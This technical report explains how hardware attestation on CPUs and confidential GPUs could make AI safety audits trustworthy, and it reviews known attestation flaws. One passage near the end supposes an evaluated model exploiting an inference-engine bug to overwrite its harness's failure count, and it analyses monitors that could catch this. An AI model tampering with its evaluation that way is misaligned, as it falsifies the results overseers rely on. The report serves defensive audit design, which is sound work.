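AMD's SEV-SNP applies the same idea to memory pages. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a separate security processor on the chip builds the virtual machine one page at a time. For each page, it hashes the current digest together with the page's address, type, permissions and a hash of its contents. Loading the same code at a different address therefore produces a different digest. The security processor finishes this digest before the guest runs its first instruction, so no guest software can alter it.

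The digest has to leave out the contents of some pages. One of these pages holds random keys that the guest uses to talk to the security processor. Including the keys would make the digest different at every launch, so the digest covers the page's address but not its contents.

### What each platform reports

The table shows where a checker would look for each part of the software. SGX and SEV-SNP give one main measurement, whereas TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves spread the information over several registers. (Nitro calls them PCRs, for platform configuration registers.)

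| Platform | Operating system | Harness or its container | Configuration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel SGX | Outside the enclave | MRENCLAVE | MRENCLAVE, if the enclave's initial contents include it |
| AMD SEV-SNP | MEASUREMENT, if the host loads the kernel at launch | MEASUREMENT, if it is in the initial memory; otherwise a policy hash in HOST_DATA | The kernel's settings in MEASUREMENT; a container policy in HOST_DATA |
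| Intel TDX | RTMR1 and RTMR2 | RTMR3, or a policy hash in MRCONFIGID | Virtual hardware in RTMR0; a container policy in MRCONFIGID |
| AWS Nitro | PCR1 | PCR2 | Identity of the parent machine in PCR3 and PCR4 |

Nitro's PCR0 covers the whole image file. PCR3 identifies the access role that the customer gave the parent machine, and PCR4 identifies the machine itself. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* shows how to calculate PCR3 and PCR4 in advance by hashing 48 zero bytes followed by the role's name or the machine's ID. This calculation applies the extend rule to an empty register, but uses the text itself instead of its hash. According to a proposed patch's description on Patchwork, Nitro locks the first 16 registers from boot, so later software can't add to them.

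Most of these platforms can also report who signed the software. SGX's MRSIGNER is a hash of the enclave signer's public key. Nitro's PCR8 measures the signing certificate, and an AMD report can include a hash of the owner's key. A company that updates its software every week may find these values convenient, because it can accept anything signed with its own key without keeping a list of approved hashes.

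For an audit, signer values are a poor substitute for measurements. A developer who holds the signing key can sign either a rigged harness or a clean one, and both will have the same signer value. The auditor should insist on MRENCLAVE or its equivalent.

A register's name is not a reliable guide to what it covers, because cloud companies set up their machines differently. Asad and colleagues describe a typical SEV-SNP launch in which MEASUREMENT covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's command line and the starting state of the processor. On Google's cloud, the same field covers the firmware, the starting state of each virtual processor and the layout of a few special pages, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*. The operating system is not in it. (Because each virtual processor contributes, renting a machine with more of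 them also changes the expected value.)

TDX has a similar but smaller problem. dstack records the kernel's hash in RTMR1, while Google records the boot loader's hash there and the kernel's in RTMR2.

SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues note in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). To record what loads after launch, clouds often use a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the security chip many computers use to store measurements. If the hypervisor runs the virtual TPM, whoever controls the hypervisor can undermine it. Google describes its virtual TPM's measurements as attested by software rather than hardware. Newer designs run the virtual TPM inside the protected virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the operating system, so the measurement of the virtual machine also covers the TPM's code.

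The cloud companies also leave their earliest boot code out of some TPM registers so that they can update it without breaking customers' checks. Google's PCR0 includes a firmware version number but not the firmware's full hash. On ordinary Amazon virtual machines with a virtual TPM, PCR0 and PCR1 are constant, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, so they will match the auditor's reference values whatever the firmware contains. An auditor has to find out what goes into each register before treating a match as evidence.

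### From the operating system to the harness file

Thijsman and colleagues observe that the most basic attestations of protected virtual machines cover only the initial launch. But the harness is often a file that the operating system opens minutes later. Engineers have three main ways to extend attestation to cover it.

**A verified read-only disk.** The Linux feature dm-verity checks a disk against a single hash. Whoever builds the disk image divides it into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block with SHA-256. A hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a new block, which the builder hashes in turn. An 8-gigabyte disk has about two million blocks, and three rounds of hashing reduce them to a single block whose hash is the root hash.

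The root hash goes in something the launch measures, such as the kernel's command line. When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the hash one level up, and so on to the root. If the operator has changed one byte of the harness on the disk, reading the block that contains it fails. The machine doesn't have to hash 8 gigabytes before it starts, and the kernel keeps checking blocks for as long as the machine runs.

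Systems for confidential containers often start with a generic guest and load the customer's containers later. The launch measurement is then the same for every customer, so something else has to specify which containers may run. Imamura describes how the open-source project Confidential Containers uses a policy file for this. The host puts the file's hash into HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID when it launches the guest, and passes the file to a program inside the guest. That program checks that the file's hash matches the one in the attestation report, and then starts only the containers that the policy permits.

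The untrusted host fills in HOST_DATA, but it gains nothing by cheating. If it enters the hash of a looser policy, the auditor sees the wrong hash in the report. The program inside rejects the policy file if the host enters the correct hash but passes a different file. HOST_DATA is 32 bytes long, according to IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), which is the length of one SHA-256 hash.

The checker makes three comparisons. The launch measurement shows that the expected guest, including the program that enforces the policy, is running. The policy hash shows which policy applies. The image hashes in the policy must match the containers that the parties approved.

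*Parma* (2023) describes a policy-based design of this kind and explains that the policy must apply for as long as the machine runs, not only at launch. Otherwise, a host could launch the expected container, wait for the secrets to arrive, and then load another container that lets an attacker in. Parma's policy lists a dm-verity root hash for every layer of every container, and the guest mounts only layers whose hashes are on the list.

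Both parties need to read the policy, not just compare its hash. *TrustMee* (2026) explains that a policy for Kata, the container runtime in Confidential Containers, also sets which commands the host may run inside a container and whether it may use debugging tools. A policy could name the right harness and still let the host open a command shell next to it. According to *TrustMee*, the Confidential Containers verification service passes only the policy's hash to the rules that decide whether to accept a machine, so those rules cannot examine what the policy allows.

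The policy is also only as trustworthy as the guest that enforces it. *SoK* (2025), a study of protected virtual machines in public clouds, found that customers of Azure's confidential container groups could attest their policy but not the virtual machine underneath, because Microsoft supplies it and its source is closed. They therefore had to trust Microsoft to enforce the policy.

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can also hash files as programs open them. It writes each file's path and hash to a log and extends each entry into a register, which can be one of TDX's runtime registers or part of a virtual TPM (Google uses PCR 10). The checker first replays the log to confirm that it matches the register, then compares each file's hash with a list of acceptable hashes. The list can also ban particular files, such as a library version with a known flaw.

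IMA suits a large, changeable system better than it suits an audit. Programs don't always open files in the same order, and the order affects the result, so the parties can't calculate a single expected value in advance and have to judge hundreds or thousands of log entries. IMA also only records an altered file, whereas dm-verity stops the machine from reading it. If the harness changes after the auditor has received the report, the evidence will be in a log that the auditor may never request again.

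For an audit, a read-only disk with a measured root hash seems the best choice. A container policy is a reasonable alternative where the cloud service requires containers. Packing a small harness into the initial file system is even simpler, and the launch measurement then covers it directly.

### The checks before anyone sends a secret

The developer and the auditor each choose a random number, called a nonce, and send it to the enclave. The enclave puts the nonce and its own public key into a request for an attestation report. Each party then checks the report it receives, in this order.

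1. **The certificate chain.** The checker confirms that the signature on the report traces back to the chip maker. On AMD, a root key certifies a key for each processor family, which certifies a key unique to the chip, which signs the report. The checker should have its own trusted copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake root with a whole chain beneath it. It should also consult AMD's list of revoked certificates.
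2. **The firmware version.** Old firmware may have known holes, so the checker sets a minimum version and rejects anything below it. AMD derives the chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, which is meant to prevent a machine with old firmware from posing as an updated one.
3. **The nonce.** The report must contain the number that this checker has just sent, which rules out a replay.
4. **The measurements and settings.** Every value that covers the firmware, operating system, container, policy or harness has to match its reference value. The checker also confirms that debugging is off, because it can let the host read the guest's memory. On AMD this is a setting in the report. On Nitro, an enclave in debug mode reports registers full of zeros.
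5. **The public key.** The checker hashes the public key it received from the enclave and confirms that the report contains the same hash.

The firmware check is less reliable on AMD's Milan processors. Asad and colleagues cite 2026 research that used software alone to extract the secret from which these chips derive their signing keys. Anyone who has a chip's secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring a minimum version does not protect against forgery. An auditor can instead refuse reports from Milan chips.

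The last step is the easiest to leave out. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists only three checks: the signature, the measurement and the nonce. These show that an approved machine exists and has just answered, but not that the checker is talking to that machine, which a party needs to know before sending its secrets. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) also distinguishes the properties of an environment from the identity of the endpoint that receives the data.

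An operator could run the approved enclave on one machine and an ordinary, unprotected program on another. When the auditor connects to the unprotected program, it forwards the nonce to the enclave and returns the enclave's report. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct. If the auditor then encrypts its questions with a key that the unprotected program supplied, the operator can read them. The fifth check detects this because the report contains the hash of the enclave's key, not the operator's. The operator could pass along the enclave's real key instead, but then only the enclave could decrypt the questions.

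A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the key fill the report's 64-byte field for the enclave's own data. If the parties want the report to cover more, such as a list of project settings, the enclave can put the hash of a longer record in the field, as attested builds do.

Checking the key protects the questions only if the private key never leaves the enclave. The parties know this only from the earlier checks, in which they reviewed the code that creates the key and matched that code's measurement. If a GPU is used, its separate report must pass too.

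The developer and the auditor should each do all of this with their own nonce and reference values. In the toy example, both would expect 3102. If the report contained 6366, the auditor would withhold its questions and the developer its weights, and they would lose only the cost of starting the machine. They should also compare the public keys they received, because different keys would mean that the operator had started two enclaves and that the weights and questions would end up on different machines.

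It makes sense for each party to tell the other that its checks have passed before either sends anything. Neither should accept the other's result in place of its own, or rely on a verification service that the other runs. The Gemini pilot did not fully meet this standard because, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, it relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, even though the model under test was also Google's.

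## Attesting the GPU together with the processor

A large model runs mostly on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory, its own firmware and usually a different maker. Intel's or AMD's report does not cover the GPU. If the operator attaches an ordinary GPU to an approved guest, every measurement described so far still matches. The guest then sends the weights and questions over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, where the operator can copy them. Administrators of the host can also read them from the GPU's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about the GPU's debugging features, such as memory dumps and performance counters.

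NVIDIA addressed this with a confidential mode, which first appeared in its Hopper generation of GPUs, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The mode works only together with a protected virtual machine. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists the requirements as SEV-SNP or TDX on the processor and a hypervisor that supports the mode. (The hypervisor only has to cooperate, and the parties still don't have to trust it.)

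NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the mode works. The most detailed independent account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), from IBM Research and Ohio State University. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver on an H100 machine, intercepted the traffic between driver and GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

### From power-on to an encrypted session

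An H100 contains several small processors that run NVIDIA's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, and its permanent boot code checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. The driver in the guest then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. This firmware passes through memory that the host can alter, so the Foundation Security Processor copies the firmware's first stage into the GPU before checking its signature. The first stage then checks the rest.

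During start-up, the driver and the GPU also establish a shared secret, from which they derive all the keys for their session (44 on an H100).

The GPU also uses a firewall to restrict the host's access. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading every address in the GPU's 16-megabyte control window, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, only 1,042 reads returned anything other than zero or an error. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do.

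The GPU can't read the guest's private memory, so the guest encrypts all data for the GPU with a session key and puts it in a staging buffer, which the host can see. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results come back the same way. Both sides keep a count of their messages, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host sends again.

The weights are unencrypted inside an H100's memory, as *Confidential LLM Inference* points out, and only the firewall protects them. To get around the firewall, an attacker would have to open the chip's package and probe the memory. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

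### The GPU's own report

NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The GPU derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses the second key to sign its attestation reports. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's verification software checks a report.

1. It follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver supplies a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
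2. It checks the signature on the report, which contains 64 records with hashes of the GPU's firmware and configuration.
3. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions, and compares the hashes.
4. If everything matches, the guest can mark the GPU as ready for work.

As with other closed firmware, a match shows only that the GPU runs a version its maker released. The verifier looks up the list for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw could still match. The parties should set a minimum version, as they do for the processor.

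NVIDIA offers the check as an open-source local verifier, which runs in the guest, and as an online Remote Attestation Service, which takes the GPU's report, does the comparison on NVIDIA's servers and returns a signed verdict. The online service is simpler to use, but anyone who took it over could approve a GPU that doesn't exist, whereas a local verifier would detect the bad signature.

Local verification still relies on NVIDIA's servers for reference values and revocation notices. NVIDIA signs both, so the host can relay them to a guest that has no network access. But the host can withhold a revocation notice, so the verifier should reject the GPU if no recent answer about revocation arrives. For an audit, the developer and the auditor would do best to get the GPU's report from the guest and each check it on their own computers.

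### Joining the two reports

Suppose an operator has two machines. The first has an ordinary GPU and runs the approved guest, whose software relies on outsiders to check the GPU. The second has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The auditor sends a nonce, and the operator passes it to both. The first machine returns a report with a valid Intel signature, the H100 returns one with a valid NVIDIA signature, and both reports contain the nonce. If the auditor checks them separately, both pass, even though the questions go to the ordinary GPU.

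A shared nonce shows that both reports are recent, but not that the two chips are working together. The guest has to provide that link, because its driver holds the encrypted session with the GPU. There are two ways to do this.

The guest checks the GPU with a verifier included in the approved image, and does not request the model weights until the GPU has passed. The parties check only the processor's report, because its measurement covers the code that checks the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key server that then sends the decryption key for the weights, encrypted with the public key in the guest's report. They warn against relying too heavily on a cloud company's key service for this. Someone who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights without any enclave.

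**An outside verifier checks both reports.** The guest passes the verifier's nonce to its GPU and collects the GPU's report. It hashes that report together with its own public key, and puts the hash and the nonce into the 64-byte field of the processor's report. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the hash matches the GPU report it received. The operator could not substitute a report from another machine without changing the guest's code, which would change the guest's measurement. This method takes more work, but each party can see which GPU and firmware are in use.

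Both methods depend on a few lines of start-up code in the guest, so the parties should read that code. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed. In Gu and colleagues' account, the user decides whether to mark the GPU as ready, which suggests that a careless start-up script could skip the check.

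The host can also replace the GPU with another during an audit. The replacement doesn't have the session keys, so it can't decrypt anything meant for the first GPU, but the guest must still repeat the whole check before it opens a new session.

### What outsiders cannot inspect

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and verification tools, but not of the GPU's firmware, the CUDA runtime or the part of the driver that programs call directly. It is also unclear which processor signs the GPU's attestation reports. An NVIDIA talk attributed the signing to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents attribute it to another processor, SEC2.

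Gu and colleagues found six paths for data between the guest and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but lets the host read and change the queue's bookkeeping. A hostile host might use this to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing memory were also unprotected, and the time some transfers took revealed their size. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA. They did not recover any weights or questions, or show that a host could change a model's answers.

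The sixth path matters most for an audit because it carries the weights, the questions and the model's compiled code. It runs through the closed-source CUDA software, so Gu and colleagues could only infer how NVIDIA protects it, and they list its security as unknown. An auditor therefore has to trust that NVIDIA's software encrypts this traffic properly, that its firmware works correctly, and that its signing keys have not leaked.

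### Several GPUs in one machine

The first software for Hopper's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per guest. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all the GPUs in a machine to one customer. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Someone who tapped those links or their switches could read whatever the GPUs send each other.

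Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink and lets the host divide an eight-GPU machine into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two protected guests at once on a machine with B300 GPUs. Each guest could see only its own pair of GPUs, and data moved within a pair at 510 gigabytes per second.

They also point out that no attestation report covers Fabric Manager, the program the host runs to configure the switches between the GPUs. The reports don't cover the routes it has set either, though a guest can see whether its connections are healthy. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable. An audit that rents all eight GPUs also avoids sharing the switches with other customers, but the host still controls the switches.

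It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, while Yin and Wang say the memory is protected by a firewall but not encrypted. Their source, Gu and colleagues, tested only an H100.

Intel and AMD are also working on ways for an approved GPU to read the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. This would remove the staging buffer and its software encryption. The processor's security software would authenticate the GPU and pass the evidence to the guest, which would make the two reports easier to join. But the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver, cited by Gu and colleagues, indicate that both Hopper and Blackwell still use staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted links only in February 2026.

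### What the protection costs

Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Apsey and colleagues at NVIDIA for their enclave's slowdown of less than 5 percent; they did not measure it in the Gemini pilot. The figure is, if anything, too high for arithmetic on the GPU, since Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. For a complete inference system, the slowdown depends heavily on the software.

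The table compares throughput with and without protection. SGLang and vLLM are public inference engines. The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, and the others come from Yin and Wang.

| GPU | Model | Workload | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | SGLang with patches for confidential mode, answers of 256 tokens | under 1% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | SGLang as shipped | 34–39% |
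| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Patched SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Patched SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8–3.6% |
| 8 B200s | Two models of about 40 billion | Training | 10–13% |
| 1 H200 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | vLLM, default settings | 11% |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | vLLM, default settings | 13–26% |
| 1 B300 | Gemma 4, 26 billion | vLLM, default settings | 28% |

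Both papers come from companies that build confidential-computing software (Confidential.ai and Phala), and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Still, both teams found that the GPU computes at almost full speed and that the slowdown comes from communication, which on a single GPU means communication with the processor. When several GPUs share the work, Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted traffic between them becomes the main cause of the slowdown, and the only cause in training.

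Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds each time the processor gives the GPU a command. In one vLLM test, each generation step needed about 185 commands, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Sending many commands as one bundle removes most of this delay.

Inference engines also normally copy results out of the GPU while it works on the next step, but in confidential mode they have to wait for each copy. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed in one test by turning off vLLM's attempt to overlap copying with computation. The penalty grows as GPUs get faster, because communication with the processor doesn't speed up with them. The same software lost about 10 percent of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, and about 26 percent on a B300.

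Many safety tests call for short answers, which make the loss larger. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was about 1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens but 14 percent for answers of 256, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing each question. Answers to multiple-choice tests are much shorter than 256 tokens.

Even so, a 30 percent loss of speed only lengthens a ten-hour evaluation to about fourteen hours, and the patches that recover the speed add code for the auditor to read. A one-time audit may do better with the unpatched engine, whereas a company serving customers all day would want the patches.

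### Models that need several machines

If a model doesn't fit in one machine, the parties have to check every part of the cluster. Four machines with eight GPUs each produce four processor reports and 32 GPU reports. If every machine communicates with every other, they also have six connections to protect. The guests at the two ends of each connection have to check each other's reports and confirm that the connection uses keys from those reports. One unchecked machine could leak the questions and its share of the weights.

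Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang measured connections between machines. The slowdown probably depends on how the developer divides the model. If each machine holds a block of consecutive layers, it passes on its results once per step of text generation. If every layer is spread over all the machines, they typically have to exchange results twice per layer, or 200 times per step for a model with 100 layers. Yin and Wang measured about 40 microseconds for one tiny copy out of a B300 in confidential mode, so 200 of these would add 8 milliseconds to every step before any data had crossed the network. An audit across several machines should therefore give each machine a block of layers if possible.

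### When two enclaves must recognise each other

Machines that check each other need each other's reference values, which creates a circular problem. Suppose the developer's inference engine runs in enclave A and the auditor's harness in enclave B. The simplest approach is to write B's hash into A's code and A's hash into B's code. But inserting B's hash changes A, so A has a new hash, which has to go into B, which changes B's hash again. In symbols, the parties need two values that satisfy both of these equations:

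hash of A = H(code of A || hash of B)

hash of B = H(code of B || hash of A)

Nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair for a secure hash function. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, avoids the problem by giving each program a way to reconstruct the other's source code instead of its hash. The theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, implies that a program can always have access to its own source. For any computable procedure f, there is a program e that does the same thing as f does when it receives e's source as an extra input:

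program e on input x = f(e, x)

An extended version covers a group of programs that all refer to each other.

Both enclaves contain the same data block, which holds A's instructions, B's instructions and some shared code. A's source consists of the shared code, the label "A", the data block and A's instructions. A writes out B's source by replacing the label with "B" and A's instructions with B's, and copying the data block unchanged. The block contains no hashes, so it needs no changes after the enclaves are measured. A then builds B's image reproducibly, calculates its measurement and compares it with the one in B's attestation report.

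Imamura tested this with two small enclaves on Amazon's Nitro platform. Each took just under seven seconds to rebuild the other and calculate its expected measurements. The enclaves did not exchange attestation reports, and the test did not involve a GPU.

For an AI audit, the main drawback is that each enclave contains the other's source code, which the developer may want to keep secret. An inference engine with all its GPU libraries would also take much longer to rebuild, although an attested build could do this beforehand. Changing one program also changes the hash of every program that refers to it, so the parties would have to replace them all.

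Imamura also compares several older solutions. One, MAGE, stores partly computed hashes instead of source code, so secret programs can take part, but its prototype needs modified versions of Intel's SGX tools. Another gives every machine the same image, so each can read its own measurement and check the others against it. A third puts the hash of a list of approved peers into a launch field such as HOST_DATA, which doesn't affect the code's measurement.

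When a model is split across several machines, they can usually all run the same image, which avoids the circular problem. For separate developer and auditor enclaves, the launch field is probably enough, because both parties can inspect the list before they send any secrets. Imamura's method is more useful in networks where enclaves join and leave with nobody present to approve a list.

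## What a valid attestation report leaves unproved

If the reports from the processor and the GPU pass every check, the developer and the auditor know which software the enclave loaded at launch. The score may still depend on a setting that the host controls and nobody hashed, or on changes to the program since it started. A report may also describe a different machine or be forged.

The most detailed public evidence on these failures comes from a security review of WhatsApp's Private Processing, a service in which a language model summarises users' messages inside enclaves so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read them. The enclaves use AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so they closely resemble the machines for an AI audit. Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses and gave it the source code and access to working machines. *Meta WhatsApp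 Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Meta fixed six of the high-severity issues and partly fixed the other two. It left eight others unresolved, all of low or informational severity.

A second firm, NCC Group (2025), spent 115 person-days on its own review. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the firm found unnecessary network interfaces in the protected machines, which a compromised host could have used to extract data.

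### Settings and files that nobody measured

Some information an enclave needs, such as network addresses and certificates, differs between machines. Engineers usually keep it out of the image so that every machine has the same measurement, and the host supplies it at start-up. WhatsApp's guests read it from a virtual disk that no measurement covered. One file on the disk set environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts. A standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library first. A Meta employee with access to the host could therefore have put a malicious library on the disk and taken control of the guest, and the attestation report would still have matched.

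Meta's guests now accept only a fixed list of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols. The file is still outside the measurement, but it can do much less harm.

This kind of filter would not be enough for an audit, because an ordinary-looking value can falsify a score. Suppose the harness reads its time limit from a settings file and counts late answers as refusals. If the host sets the limit to 0.1 seconds, nearly every answer arrives late and the model appears very safe. Any setting that affects the score should be part of the measured image, or the enclave should sign it together with the result.

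The reviewers found a similar flaw in the ACPI tables, which the host passes to the guest to describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs during start-up, with access to memory. The reviewers demonstrated that a table for a fake device could write a value they chose into the guest's memory without changing the launch measurement. Meta replaced its boot software with a version that checks the tables against an expected hash. The launch measurement covers that hash, so the host can't change the hash unnoticed.

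Kernel options need the same care. Meta had not switched on the recommended protections against Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the processor's predictions about what a program will do next, but now does so through the kernel's command line. The command line may also contain the root hash of the disk that holds the harness. On a platform that does not measure the command line, the operator could supply an altered disk and its matching root hash, and dm-verity would accept every block.

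Imamura points out that a library installed in the surrounding system can change without changing the program's own hash, so pinning the harness is not enough, and the measurement of the guest has to cover the library too. If the harness downloads a package after launch, the guest should check the package against a hash in the measured image before using it. An encrypted disk still needs to be measured. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws in confidential-computing systems that use LUKS2, a common Linux format for encrypted disks. The flaws let someone with access to the disks read secret data and modify the contents.

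### Hashes that leave something out

Sometimes a measurement covers less than it appears to. Meta publishes one hash for each folder of private files, such as model weights. It hashes every file, then hashes those results together in alphabetical order of filename, but doesn't include the filenames in the hash.

A developer could use the same method in an audit. Suppose a folder contains a file of cautious weights followed by a file of commercial weights, and the inference engine loads whichever file is named "model". The engine loads the cautious weights if the developer names the files "model" and "spare", and the commercial weights if the developer names them "backup" and "model". The folder's hash is the same in both cases because the contents are in the same order.

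This is one of the issues Meta left unresolved. It replied that its private files cannot carry code that would run in the enclave. That may be adequate for protecting messages, but someone could falsify an audit score just by swapping the weights. Hess and colleagues recommend packing the folder into a single archive that preserves the file names, then hashing the archive.

The approved software can also omit a check or fail to enforce it. WhatsApp's guests originally did not verify the GPU's attestation report. They checked their private files, but the main program could start even if that check failed. Before Meta fixed both problems, a matching measurement would have confirmed only that the guest was running the software with these gaps.

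Hess and colleagues also describe how an insider could deliberately create such a gap. The boot firmware is supposed to compare all 32 bytes of the kernel's hash with the expected value. An engineer could replace it with a version that compares only the first four. This version passes every ordinary test, so it gets approved, and its measurement becomes the reference value. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for the engineer to try variants of a malicious start-up file until one matches.

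At the time of the review, Meta was compiling this firmware by hand, so nothing showed that it was built from reviewed source code. Meta has since automated its builds, but outsiders still can't fully reproduce the images.

Tests with deliberately bad inputs would have exposed many of the flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The parties to an audit can run such tests in a rehearsal with harmless data. They could supply an altered weights file, an unexpected setting and a GPU outside confidential mode, and check that the enclave refuses each one.

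### Changes after launch

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with testing models that have advanced hacking skills. They write that if such a model altered its harness, weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the instance would stop at once. Ordinary launch measurement would not detect such a change, because the hash is taken only at launch.

In the toy example from the section on measured launch, the register holds 3102 once the harness has loaded. Suppose twenty minutes later the model exploits a bug in the inference engine and overwrites the harness's failure count in memory. Writing to memory doesn't add anything to the register, so it still holds 3102. If the auditor requests a new report with a new nonce, the chip signs 3102 again. Even if the value did change, the chip would not stop the machine. Somebody would have to request a report, notice the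 mismatch and act on it.

A model that takes control of the guest would be in much the same position as the administrator in the paper's example, who logs in after the chip has signed the hash.

Changes to the harness file can be detected after attestation. If the model alters the file on a disk protected by dm-verity, the next attempt to read the altered block fails. IMA would record the altered file when a program next opened it. But a harness that is already running may never read its file again, so the change could go undetected.

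To detect the change, a monitor would have to examine memory during the run from somewhere the model can't reach. A monitor in the guest's kernel would fail if the model took over the kernel, so the monitor would have to run at a higher privilege level. It would also have to distinguish tampering from normal operation. The count of failures is supposed to change, so there is no fixed value to compare it with. If the harness is a Python script, even its code is in memory as ordinary data, so a monitor that hashed only machine instructions would miss a change to it.

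Periodic checks also leave gaps. If the monitor hashes 2 gigabytes per second, it needs 40 seconds to go through 80 gigabytes of weights, and the model could alter some weights and restore them between checks. Finally, the monitor would need to be able to stop the run or prevent the enclave from signing the score.

EVOLVE, the research system that monitors memory writes and jumps, does part of this, but its prototype runs without Linux or a GPU. For now, putting the harness in a separate protected virtual machine is more practical. A model that takes over its inference engine can then send misleading answers, but it can't edit the score directly unless it also finds a flaw in how the harness reads those answers.

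### A genuine report from the wrong machine

An operator can answer an auditor's request with a genuine report from another machine. The nonce rules out old reports, and the public key in the report ensures that only the enclave can read what the auditor sends. WhatsApp's original design lacked a nonce, so an attacker who once extracted an enclave's connection key could have saved the matching report and used both on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes in each report a random number that the user's app sends when it opens a connection.

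Trail of Bits recommends tying the report to the whole handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on temporary keys. This would matter if an attacker had stolen the enclave's connection key while the enclave was still running. The attacker's fake server could forward the user's random number to the real enclave over its own connection, then pass the fresh report back to the user. This fails if the report covers the handshake, because the user's handshake with the fake server differs from the fake server's handshake with the enclave.

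Even a properly bound report does not show who physically controls the machine. AMD certifies every suitable chip it makes, and WhatsApp's app accepted all of them. Hess and colleagues note that signing keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online, and that AMD still issues seven-year certificates for those processors. A Meta insider could have used one of these keys to impersonate an enclave.

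Meta now registers the chips in its own servers and publishes hashes of their certificates. The reviewers consider this a partial fix, since outsiders can't tell whether a registered chip is sound. The parties to an audit could similarly ask the host for the chip's identity in advance and reject reports from any other chip. This would block reports signed with keys stolen elsewhere, but not those signed with a key that the host has extracted from its own machine.

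### Forged reports

A dishonest host may be able to make the chip sign a false statement without stealing a key. AMD's security processor runs firmware, and some old versions have flaws that let an attacker replace it. The malicious firmware can then report the latest version number. WhatsApp's app relied on the version in the report until the reviewers pointed out that AMD's certificate for the signing key also includes the version, and that the malicious firmware can't alter the certificate. The app now compares the two.

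Keysight (2025) describes a physical attack on AMD servers with older DDR4 memory. Researchers recorded the encrypted launch measurement of an approved virtual machine. While a virtual machine with a back door was starting, they replaced its measurement with the recorded one, which they didn't need to decrypt. The security processor then attested that the second machine was genuine.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, which extracts keys from machines with the newer DDR5 memory. The attacker needs physical access to place a device between the processor and its memory and record the encrypted traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs under $1,000 and the attack affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

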